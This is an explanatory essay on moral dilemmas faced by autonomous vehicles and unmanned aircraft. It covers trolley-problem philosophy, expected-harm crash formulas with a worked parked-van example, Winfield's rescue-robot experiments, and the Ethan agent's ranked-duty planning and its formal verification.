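# Ethical dilemmas for autonomous vehicles and unmanned systems

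## What makes a choice a moral dilemma for a machine

Autonomous vehicles are cars, trucks and buses that software can drive without a person at the controls. They are one kind of unmanned system, a vehicle or robot that has no crew aboard and is controlled by software, a remote operator or both. Other unmanned systems include delivery drones, crewless ships, robots that search collapsed buildings, and armed aircraft. Any of these machines may face a situation where it cannot avoid all harm and its next movement affects who is harmed. A car without enough road left to stop may have to hit one person or another. A drone that loses power over a town has to come down somewhere. These situations are forced choices, and somebody determines beforehand, by design or by neglect, what the machine will do.

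People disagree widely about how a machine should handle a moral dilemma. Some would program it to minimise expected injury. Others would have it follow a ranking of duties, share out risk fairly, or use priorities set by its owner or the public. Still others would have it stop or call for a human operator. Some engineers and philosophers regard the question as a distraction from ordinary safety work. The debate over cars is recent, though it draws on much older philosophy. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a literature review that dates the first paper on the subject to 2014.

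In the broad sense common in machine ethics, a moral dilemma is a choice in which every available action breaks some moral norm that applies. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) use such a definition in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, where the agent has two options and each violates at least one considered judgment, meaning a common-sense agreement about what is good or bad in particular cases. They add that a machine has no common sense unless engineers build some in, so it can get stuck where no person would. Their example is an agent unsure whether it ought to kill people or bake them a cake.

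Forced choices and moral dilemmas overlap but are not the same. A forced choice is nearly always a dilemma in the broad sense, because harming anybody breaks a norm. But a dilemma need not resemble a crash. A care robot also faces one when it must either report a patient's secret drinking or keep the patient's confidence.

### Genuine and apparent dilemmas

Philosophers usually require more than this before they call something a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* lists three features: the agent ought to do each of two actions, can do either of them, and cannot do both. In a genuine dilemma, it is also true that neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon, and its owner, no longer in his right mind, asks for it back. The borrower ought to repay his debts and ought to protect people from harm, but hardly anybody doubts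 that protecting people comes first, so this is not a genuine dilemma. In Jean-Paul Sartre's harder example, a student in occupied France can leave to fight the Germans or stay with his mother, who has no other consolation in life, and it is far from obvious that either duty outweighs the other.

W. D. Ross gave the standard analysis of the easier kind of conflict in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He called a duty prima facie if it binds unless a weightier duty in the same situation overrides it. Keeping promises and preventing harm are both prima facie duties. When they conflict, the agent's actual duty is whichever weighs more in the circumstances, and a person who acts on it does nothing wrong. Ross did not rank the duties in a fixed order, so a trivial promise gives way to preventing a serious harm, but an important promise may outweigh preventing a mild one. An automated car that crosses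 a solid centre line to let an ambulance through faces this kind of conflict, and it breaks a rule without giving anyone grounds for complaint.

Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that in some conflicts a person does wrong whatever he chooses. Their argument starts from moral residue, which is the remorse, or the sense of owing somebody an apology or compensation, that remains after the choice. Suppose Sartre's student leaves his mother to fight in the war. He will feel remorse for abandoning her, and that remorse is fitting. If he had stayed, he would have felt equally fitting remorse for not fighting. If remorse is fitting only when a person has done wrong, then the student does wrong whichever he chooses.

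Critics object first that calling the student's feeling remorse rather than regret assumes the argument's conclusion. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain without having done anything wrong. Critics also reject the premise that guilt and apology fit only wrongdoers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case of Bill, a driver who kills a seven-year-old boy whose sled skids under his car. Bill was driving carefully, within the speed limit and with the right of way, and could not have seen the boy coming. He feels guilty all the same, and most people would find it strange if he did not. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) makes a similar point: someone who breaks an obligation may owe an explanation or compensation even if breaking it was not wrong. These replies seem to show that residue alone does not prove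 a dilemma genuine, though they leave open whether genuine dilemmas exist.

There is also a logical argument against genuine dilemmas. Suppose an agent ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both. Many logicians of obligation accept two principles: agglomeration, by which an agent who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both together, and the principle that "ought" implies "can". Together, these imply that the agent can do both, which contradicts the starting point. So either genuine dilemmas are impossible or one of the principles is false. Williams rejected agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's picture of moral conflict but thinks he gave up too much, and would make agglomeration conditional on "ought" implying "can".

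Those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist argue that an agent can avoid doing wrong even when the options are perfectly symmetrical. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, her duty is to save one or the other, and she does not wrong the person she fails to reach. This argument is more convincing when the agent has several good options than when every feasible action is morally forbidden. Crash cases are of the second kind, because few people would readily say that a car has a duty to hit either the pedestrian or the cyclist.

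*Virtue Ethics for Robots* (Hicks, 2014) argues that machines do face genuine moral dilemmas. In one of its two cases, a child runs out between parked cars on a narrow street, in front of an automated car that carries one passenger and has no time to brake. Veering into the parked cars risks the passenger's life. Hicks argues that no course of action here is ethically correct and that the fitting human response is regret, which robots do not experience. Bill's case suggests some caution about inferring a dilemma from regret, since regret would be fitting even if one of the two options were right. For machines, the practical side of residue matters more. A car cannot explain itself to a bereaved family or compensate them, so if anyone owes the family an explanation or compensation, it is a person or a company.

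Some dilemmas are only apparent and arise from ignorance. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, notes that nearly every moral theorist accepts that there are cases where the conflict would dissolve if the agent knew more. Theorists disagree over whether all dilemmas are like this in principle. A car whose cameras cannot tell a drifting plastic bag from a toddler is in that position, and it cannot get better data in the half-second it has to respond. Engineers therefore have a good reason to keep the broad definition, because the software has to produce some movement whether the conflict is genuine, overridable or a product of bad data.

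### The trolley cases

Most writing on driverless cars approaches these questions through the trolley problem. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) began with a pilot about to crash who can steer from a more to a less inhabited area. She compared this case with that of a judge who can stop a murderous riot and save five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. To make the two cases more alike, she replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who must steer onto a track where five men are working or one where a single man is working, and will kill anyone on the track he enters. Foot asks why the driver should steer towards the one man when it would be appalling for the judge to sacrifice one life for five.

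Foot's answer distinguished negative duties, which are duties to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, which are duties to aid them. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to bring aid, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. She offered this distinction in place of the doctrine of double effect, which separates harms a person aims at from harms the person merely foresees.

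Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, describes a case that this answer does not cover. The driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that would turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. If she throws it, she kills one person, whereas if she does nothing, she lets five die. On Foot's account she should not throw it, but Thomson thought that she may. A surgeon, however, may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients, although he too would be killing one to save five. For Thomson, the trolley problem is to explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. She later decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, and *Thomson's Trolley Problem* describes and disputes this change of mind.

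The tram driver's situation is not a dilemma in the strict sense. Ladd (2021) argues this in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, adding that Foot never meant it as one. Her text supports him, since she thought it clear what the driver should do. Everyone Thomson asked agreed that he may turn, and some said that he must. In Ross's terms, the duty to the five overrides the duty to the one. The puzzle is how to reconcile that verdict with others that seem equally secure, which is why Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, treats the trolley problem as a paradox. The driver's choice is still a dilemma in the broad sense, because he kills somebody on either track. A separate dispute is whether such cases can teach vehicle designers anything, which LaCroix (2022) denies in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* and Keeling (2019) defends in *Why Trolley Problems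 Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book on self-driving cars Hölzer reviews, liken a car that swerves to save a larger group to Thomson's bystander. The trolley driver seems a closer match, because the car's own motion threatens people. Thomson remarks that a driver who does nothing still drives his trolley into the five. This carries over to a moving car, for which holding course is one of the options and needs a justification like the rest.

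### How a dilemma appears inside a machine

*Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) divides driving software into three parts: perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings. Planning chooses the route, then manoeuvres such as a lane change, then the exact motion that carries out each manoeuvre. Control converts that motion into steering angles and speeds. The dilemma arises in the last stage of planning, when the trajectory planner generates possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one.

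A typical planner chooses a path using hard and soft constraints. A planned path may never break a hard constraint, such as staying within the grip of the tyres or, normally, not touching any other road user. It may break a soft constraint, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or braking gently, but doing so adds a penalty. The planner discards every path that breaks a hard constraint and chooses the remaining path with the lowest total penalty. If crossing the centre line adds 50 points and passing within a metre of a cyclist adds 80, the car crosses the line, provided that nothing is coming the other way.

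In a forced choice, the planner's first step rejects every path, because the car could satisfy each hard constraint by itself but no path satisfies them all. The logical argument against dilemmas has the same structure. The software applies agglomeration, combining its separate requirements into one, and the car cannot meet the combined requirement, which conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Tyre grip is a physical limit, so the constraint that gives way must be one that a person wrote. The engineers may have demoted "touch nobody" to a soft constraint with a very high penalty, in which case the planner compares collisions by their penalties. Or they may have supplied a fallback manoeuvre, an action that the system takes by default when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping in lane. Either way the car acts, and the penalties or the default amount to a moral ranking,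 even if the engineer who set them was thinking about smooth braking.

Charisi and colleagues describe a software agent that works with principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". A separate component labels each possible action with the principles it would infringe. The agent faces a dilemma when every possible action has at least one such label.

Physical limits are the most obvious source of such situations, since a vehicle at speed needs distance to stop and an aircraft cannot stop at all. Rules can also conflict, as when a car can give a cyclist the legal clearance only by illegally crossing a line. Equipment failure is another source. Paulo and Kirchmair imagine an empty car whose brakes fail as it approaches a red light with five pedestrians ahead, where the only way to save them is to steer another automated vehicle, a microcar with one passenger, into its path.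 They admit that the case is somewhat far-fetched, but brake failure is realistic, and the drone that loses power over a town is a similar case in the air. A mission can also conflict with safety. The second case in Hicks is an autonomous weapon ordered to engage an enemy squad that has barricaded itself in a small building with a dozen children. Attacking would risk the children's lives, but if the weapon holds back, the squad may escape and do harm later.

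The designers may have caused some of these conflicts themselves. Philosophers distinguish dilemmas that the world imposes on an agent from those that the agent's own earlier wrongdoing creates, and a car that drives too fast past a blind spot has at least partly caused any dilemma that follows.

Machines also differ from people in the timing of the decision. A human driver has well under a second and mostly reacts, while a designer has months and can consult lawyers. Charisi and colleagues point out that in systems that reason from explicit rules, the designers choose the ethical theory before they build the system and it stays the same throughout use, which allows careful argument and advance testing. When software learns to drive from examples, people still make the choice beforehand, but it is harder to find because it lies in which examples they select and what the training rewards.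 But deciding early means that designers don't know the particulars of the situation. Hicks observes that the weapon in his example could drive everyone out of the building with smoke or call for human support, and that thinking of such options takes creativity on the spot. A planner may miss them because it compares only the options it can generate.

A driver makes one decision in one emergency, but a manufacturer also has to set a policy that every car in the fleet will follow whenever the same situation recurs. If that policy carries a one-in-ten chance of killing somebody, it will cause about a hundred deaths in every thousand such encounters.

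### The parked-van case

A road example with numbers makes it possible to compare the rival proposals. A car with one passenger is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead. The car's system takes 0.3 s to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, and the car covers about 4 m in that time. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 12 m, so the car needs about 16 m to stop but has only 10 m. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h, about 0.8 s after the pedestrian's first step into the road.

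It could also swerve left, toward a cyclist, or right, toward a parked car with somebody sitting in it. The risks of death are as follows, and the risk is zero for anyone not listed under an option.

| Option | Person at risk | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Pedestrian | 0.10 |
| Swerve left | Cyclist | 0.06 |
| Swerve right | Passenger | 0.04 |
| Swerve right | Person in the parked car | 0.03 |

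The speeds and distances follow from ordinary mechanics. The risks are invented for illustration, and a real planner would at best have rough estimates of them. The case also assumes that either swerve would miss the pedestrian. A car that used all its grip for steering could move sideways by only about 0.7 m before it reached the pedestrian, which might well not be enough.

Under those assumptions, every path the car can physically take breaks the constraint against endangering people. Braking in lane is what most people would expect of a car, but it leaves the largest single risk on the pedestrian. Swerving left moves the danger to a cyclist who was not at risk until the car changed course. Swerving right splits the danger between the passenger, who has trusted the vehicle with her life, and a stranger in a parked car.

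## Choosing the action with the least expected harm

One way to settle the parked-van case is to have the car do whatever is likely to hurt people least. Nyholm (2018) lists harm minimisation among the main options for programming crashes, alongside always giving priority to the car's owner. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right action is the one with the best overall consequences and everybody's welfare counts equally. A machine cannot know exactly what will follow from a swerve, so it has to compare expected harm. For an action *a*, the formula is

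$$E(a) = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} P_i(k \mid a)\, s(k)$$

where *i* runs over the people affected and *k* over the injuries each of them might suffer. $P_i(k \mid a)$ is the probability that person *i* suffers injury *k* if the machine does *a*, and $s(k)$ is the severity of that injury. The machine works out the total for every action open to it and takes the action with the lowest.

Only deaths count in the parked-van case, so a death has severity 1 and every other outcome has severity 0. The expected harm is then 0.10 for braking in lane, 0.06 for swerving left, and 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 for swerving right, so the car swerves left, towards the cyclist.

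The argument for this result starts from equality. The formula gives the same weight to the lives of the pedestrian, the cyclist, the passenger and the person in the parked car. In a thousand such encounters, braking would kill about 100 people, swerving right about 70 and swerving left about 60. A manufacturer that programs its cars to brake therefore accepts about 40 more deaths than if it programmed them to swerve left, and it needs a good reason for doing so.

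Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, also describes practical advantages. Calculating expected harm always produces a recommended action, whereas a car that follows fixed rules may stop abruptly on a fast road when those rules conflict. The calculation also accounts for how likely each outcome is. A car programmed to avoid other vehicles whatever the consequences might accelerate for a 1% chance of escape, when braking would have led to a much gentler crash. After a crash, investigators can check the calculation to see why the car acted as it did.

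### Where the inputs come from

A planner estimates the probability of a collision by predicting where other road users will go. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network to predict a range of possible positions for each road user, with higher probabilities closer to the most likely path. For each path the car could take, the planner calculates the probability of a collision by adding up the probabilities of the positions the car would overlap at each moment.

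Severity depends largely on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. When road user A collides with road user B, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A + m_B}$$

where *m* is mass and *u* is the speed of one road user relative to the other at impact. The planner gets *u* from their two speeds, *v*, and the angle *α* between their directions of travel:

$$u^2 = (v_A - v_B\cos\alpha)^2 + (v_B\sin\alpha)^2$$ Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kg and hits a 75 kg pedestrian, who is almost still, at 36 km/h. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2. An injury curve converts that change into the probability of a serious injury. It is S-shaped: nearly flat at low speeds, then steep, then flat again near certainty. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, using American crash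 records. They multiply harm by collision probability at each moment and take the highest product along the path as that person's risk. Their planner averages these risks across road users and combines the average with terms for fairness.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same product of probability and harm in software that learns to drive by trial and error. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) examines a choice between hitting a group of pedestrians and hitting a rigid barrier, and varies the number of people in the car and on the road.

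The severity scores are harder to justify than the probabilities. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, calls them the most morally difficult part of the formula, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, doubt that ethical considerations fit on a single scale. A Google patent that Goodall discusses in his 2016 article gives an example of such a scale. In it, a car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light could move into the left lane to see better. The patent gives a large truck hitting the car a score of 5,000 and a probability of 0.01%, which adds 0.5 to the total. It gives the car hitting a pedestrian a score of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which adds 1. With the other listed dangers, the total is 8 if the car isn't planning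 to turn right, so the move is worthwhile only if the better view is worth more than 8. The figures are only examples, but they make hitting a pedestrian twenty times as bad as a collision with a truck, and no crash data could establish that ratio.

A simulation study gives some support for counting the risk to passengers and strangers alike. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) compared three planners in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The first minimised the risk to its own car, the second minimised the risk to other road users, and the third minimised the average of the two. Compared with the first planner, the third reduced the risk to others by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7%. The second planner had the highest total risk because it put so much risk on its own car. However, the simulated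 road users never reacted to the car, and the researchers measured success with the same risk model that the planners used, so the result is not evidence of fewer injuries on real roads.

### Winfield's rescue robots

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested physical robots that choose actions by predicting their consequences. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, one attraction of this approach is that a simulation can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build duties or virtues into a robot.

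In the researchers' opening example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. Each outcome gets a danger score of 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision or 10 for a fall into the hole. If the robot stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, they collide and both score 4. The robot takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, and considers its own safety only when all its actions leave the person equally safe, so here it chooses the collision. Choosing the lowest total score would also favor the collision, 8 against 10, but the robot's rule puts the person's safety strictly before its own.

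In the experiments, small wheeled robots stood in for the people, and the hole was a virtual square on the arena floor. Every half second, the rescuer simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. The other robots could not detect the hole, but they turned away from anything that came close, so the rescuer could save one by driving into its path. On its own, the rescuer always avoided the hole. When one other robot was in danger, the rescuer kept it out of the hole in every run.

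The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at about the same time. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) reports that the rescuer saved one robot in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In the 14 failures, the rescuer had enough time to save one robot, but it set off towards one, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time. Winfield says that it "dithers". It restarted its simulation every half second and had no mechanism for keeping to its first choice when the two robots were in nearly equal danger. Most of the successes happened by chance, when one robot started slightly earlier or from a slightly different place.

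Winfield and his colleagues left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought ethicists should decide it. That seems only partly right. Which robot to save is an ethical question, but a rule that keeps the rescuer on its chosen course favours neither robot and would probably have prevented many of the failures. The experiment also qualifies Goodall's point that the calculation always recommends an action, because the rescuer had a recommendation every half second and still saved neither robot in 14 runs. A car's planning software also recalculates while driving, so a car that wavered between the cyclist and the parked car could lose the 0.8 s it had. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding a penalty for changing course.

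Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the design on a five-by-five grid, small enough for software to check every possible run. They proved that if the robot registered that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, the person never fell into the hole. They could not prove that nobody would fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Proofs like this can show that a machine follows its scores correctly, but they cannot show whether the scores are right.

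### The helmeted motorcyclist

Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises expected harm will hit the helmeted rider, because she is more likely to survive. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall objects that such a rule considers only the collective benefit and ignores equity, consistently favouring riders without helmets over riders with them. The philosopher Patrick Lin gave the same example in 2014 and added that cars might also aim for Volvos because of their good safety record. He wrote that such a system "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*).

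The same thing can happen in the parked-van case. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 0.06 only because she is wearing a helmet, and would be 0.08 without it. The car then steers towards her because of her helmet, since without it the lowest total would be 0.07 and the car would swerve right.

A defender of harm minimisation can reply that the calculation left out how riders would respond to the policy. Reason's *Applied Philosophy* points out that targeting helmeted riders gives them an incentive to go without helmets, which makes injuries more likely in other, more common accidents. Zócalo Public Square cites a federal estimate that helmets reduce deaths by 22% to 42%, so even a modest fall in helmet use could cause more deaths than the targeting prevented, and the policy would then fail to minimise harm. But this reply depends on riders changing their behaviour because of a very rare kind of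 crash. If they didn't, the car would go back to targeting helmeted riders, and most people who find the policy unfair would presumably still find it unfair.

The other reply is to keep some information out of the calculation, as Goodall suggests in his 2016 article. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age and gender, and they say that requirements from ethics committees support this. It is hard to decide what else to exclude. Goodall quotes crash statistics showing that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a similar crash, and that a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. Few people would want a car to aim at young men for that reason. Yet a planner that ignored the difference between a pedestrian and a person inside a car would be dangerous. Ignoring helmets while counting car bodies may well be defensible, but the justification has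 to come from an idea of fairness, since minimising harm would use all the information available.

### Putting an uninvolved person in danger

When the car changes course to save the pedestrian, it endangers a cyclist who had been safe, did nothing to invite the risk and never agreed to it. Goodall describes another patent that raises a similar problem in ordinary driving. A car in the middle lane of a motorway moves away from a large truck on its left and closer to a small car on its right, because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone having consented to the exchange.

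Defenders of the formula reply that holding course also imposes a risk, on the pedestrian. They add that the swerve does not use the cyclist, since it would save the pedestrian just as well if the cyclist were not there. In this respect it resembles the choice of Thomson's bystander, who turns the trolley onto a track where one person happens to be.

The second reply has limits because the formula does not distinguish between redirecting a danger and using a person to block it. In a well-known variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Pushing him minimises expected harm, since one person dies instead of five, but many people think it is wrong. Paulo and Kirchmair's microcar case is a road version, in which another car's software would steer the microcar into the path of a car with failed brakes. Popular Science's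 *The Mathematics of Murder* imagines networked cars that would send one car in front of a speeding truck to deflect it from a school bus. It calls the prospect terrifying but concludes that the greater good is the only viable rule. Anyone who accepts the swerve towards the cyclist but rejects these cases needs a constraint in addition to the formula.

A compromise is to give extra weight to harm to uninvolved people. Suppose the risks to the cyclist and the person in the parked car count *w* times, while the passenger's counts once because she chose to travel in the car. The totals are then 0.10 for braking, 0.06*w* for swerving left and 0.04 + 0.03*w* for swerving right. The car swerves left if *w* is below 1.33, swerves right if it is between 1.33 and 2, and brakes if it is above 2. So even a fairly small extra weight changes what the car does, and any *w* above 1 means the calculation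 no longer counts everyone equally.

### Adding up harms to different people

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek rejected adding up different people's losses. He imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He reasoned that a loss is always a loss to somebody, and none of the six stands to lose more than their own life.

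Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, among other philosophers, have answered Taurek. Suppose there is one person on each side, with equally strong claims to be saved, and then a second person joins one side. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer's life seems to have made no difference to the decision. Taurek could reply that it did, because the newcomer now has the same half chance of rescue as the others. That position is consistent, but it would also mean tossing a coin between saving one person and saving a thousand.

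Another reply suits machines better, because engineers choose a policy before anyone knows who will need help. Suppose six people have an equal chance of being the one who needs the whole dose. A policy of saving the five gives each person a five-in-six chance of survival, while a coin toss gives each one in two, so all six would prefer the first policy. Taurek accepted a similar argument for public rescue services, whose resources belong to everyone they might serve. The argument is weaker on the roads, where people are not equally uncertain about which position they will be in. Someone who cycles every day and never travels by car knows which side of the parked-van case she is likely to be on.

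The choice in this case also depends on adding people's risks together. Swerving right scores worse than swerving left only because the formula adds the passenger's 0.04 to the 0.03 of a person in another vehicle, although neither faces as much danger as the cyclist would. Goodall suggests giving disproportionately more weight to higher risks of death. Squaring each person's risk before adding is a simple way to do this and gives 0.0100 for braking, 0.0036 for swerving left and 0.0025 for swerving right. The car would then swerve right, which fits better with views that aim for fairness between individuals.

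### Errors in the estimates

The gap between 0.06 and 0.07 is small. Suppose the cyclist's 0.06 comes from a 60% chance of hitting her and a 10% chance that the impact kills her. If the real chance of hitting her is 75%, her risk is 0.075 and the car should have swerved right. Two smaller errors can also make the planner pick the wrong side, such as underestimating the left total by 8% and overestimating the right total by 8%.

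Errors of this size are to be expected. Goodall notes that experts can confidently predict the outcomes of only the most catastrophic crashes. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, find that existing methods either fit equations to data, and may fail in situations the data don't cover, or simplify severely, for instance by treating every road user as a circle. Their own method covers each vehicle with several overlapping circles and deliberately overestimates the chance of a collision. This is sensible when the aim is to keep clear of everybody, but it could mislead in a forced choice, because the planner may reject the least harmful option if it overestimates that option's harm more than the others'. Leaving information out for the sake of fairness adds further error. If the planner assumes that the person in the parked car is 20 when they are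 70, the correct figure might be 0.09 instead of 0.03.

The usual reply is that choosing wrongly between two close options adds little expected harm. If the cyclist's true risk is 0.08, swerving left adds only 0.01 to the expected deaths compared with swerving right, and it is still better than braking. This is a good answer for random errors but less convincing for biased ones, because every car in a fleet runs the same model. If the model estimates cyclists' risk at 0.06 when it is really 0.09, a thousand encounters will kill about 90 people, all of them cyclists, whereas swerving right would have killed 70. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in their risk model automatically influences the planner's ethical decisions. Choosing the option with the lowest estimate adds to the problem, because that option is more likely than the others to be one whose harm the planner has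 underestimated.

The table leaves out what may be the most important estimate in the parked-van case, the chance *q* that a swerving car still hits the pedestrian. This might happen because the car has only about 0.7 m of space to move sideways. If such a collision carries the same 0.10 risk of death, swerving left has an expected harm of 0.06 + 0.10*q*, and braking in lane has the lowest expected harm once *q* is above 0.4. The real threshold is probably lower, because a car that uses all its grip to steer cannot brake and would hit the pedestrian at close to 50 km/h instead of 36.

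## Ranking duties and breaking the least serious one

Adding up expected harm requires a number for every risk, and a large enough total can outweigh any other objection. A designer who dislikes this can instead rank the machine's duties by seriousness and have it break the least serious one when it cannot keep them all. A car would then cross a solid line to avoid denting a parked vehicle, and dent the parked vehicle to avoid hitting a child, but it would not hit the child to save any amount of property. Ross would have objected to a fixed order, since he thought the weight of a duty depends on the circumstances. But this approach keeps his idea that a duty still counts when a weightier one overrides it. It also gives an answer when every option breaks a rule, whereas a simple veto on rule-breaking, like the one in the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin's group designed for armed robots,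 would block them all.

### The Ethan agent

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to unmanned aircraft. It introduced Ethan, a language for programming the part of an aircraft's software that makes high-level decisions. An Ethan program has beliefs about its surroundings, goals, and a library of plans written by programmers. In normal flight it uses these plans, which are assumed to comply with the Rules of the Air, the aviation counterpart of traffic law. Ethical reasoning starts only when no plan fits the situation or a plan the program has tried isn't working.

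The program then asks a separate route planner for new plans, and the planner labels each one with the ethical concerns it risks breaking. The researchers start from four general concerns, each a duty stated as a prohibition, in descending order of gravity: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, do not damage property. Designers have to make these concrete for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may injure somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but is harmless in the air. Each concrete concern has a rank, with 1 the least grave.

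To compare two plans, the program starts at the gravest rank and selects the plan that breaks fewer concerns there. If they tie, it compares them at the next rank down, and so on. Plans that tie at every rank are equally ethical. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries sort words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. One breach at rank 4 therefore outweighs any number of breaches at ranks 1 to 3. The program considers only whether a plan risks breaking a concern, not how bad or how likely the breach would be.

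With this method, programmers don't have to write exceptions into the duties. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a similar program that ranks protection of life above truthfulness. When an attacker asks where somebody is, the program chooses a false answer, although no rule allows lying to save a life. It can still report that the chosen action broke the duty of truthfulness. Such a record from a vehicle would help the people who have to explain a crash.

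### Three emergencies in an unmanned aircraft

Dennis and her colleagues tested Ethan on three scenarios drawn from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. They wrote the planner's answers by hand, so the scenarios show how the program chooses between plans, not how it would find them.

In the first case, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Damaging the unmanned aircraft has rank 1, the least serious, followed by hitting airport hardware at rank 2, hitting people at rank 3 and hitting a manned aircraft at rank 4. Continuing straight on risks a breach at rank 4, turning right risks breaches at ranks 3 and 1, and turning left risks breaches at ranks 2 and 1, so the aircraft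 turns left. The label for turning right omits the rank 2 risk of hitting the runway lights on that side. This does not change the outcome here, but the program cannot detect the omission.

The second scenario begins in cruising flight, with another aircraft approaching head-on. The program turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder turns to match. With no lawful plans left, the program requests others. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same collision risk, also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3), and breaks a rule against flying below 500 feet (rank 2). The program turns left first. When the intruder matches that turn too, the program returns to base, because both remaining plans carry a rank 4 risk but the landing adds a rank 3 risk.

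In the third, the aircraft is short of fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to come down.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

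Only the field with people has a breach at rank 5, so the program rejects it first. The road and the field with power lines are tied at rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a breach at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. If the program had counted breaches without ranking them, the road and the field with people would have tied at two each.

A rank applies only within its own scenario, since hitting people is rank 3 on the runway and rank 5 in the fuel emergency. On the runway, hitting a manned aircraft ranks as more serious than hitting a person on foot, presumably because the collision could kill several people. If so, the order already reflects a judgment about the amount of harm.

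### What the proof covers

The researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program, to test Ethan's choices in the intruder scenario. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail, so the checker went through every order in which the aircraft might try the plans. It confirmed that whenever the chosen plan violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious. The checker had 54 states to explore, and each of the four properties took 21 to 25 seconds to check on an ordinary desktop computer. Dennis and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave open whether the method would scale to larger problems.

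The result shows that the program obeys its ranking, but not that the ranking is correct. The paper's abridged code for the brake failure mistakenly prints the four ranks in reverse, with damage to the unmanned aircraft as the gravest and a collision with a manned aircraft as the least grave. An aircraft running this code would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it followed its ranking would still succeed. The labels need checking too. The longer version of the work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), claims only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

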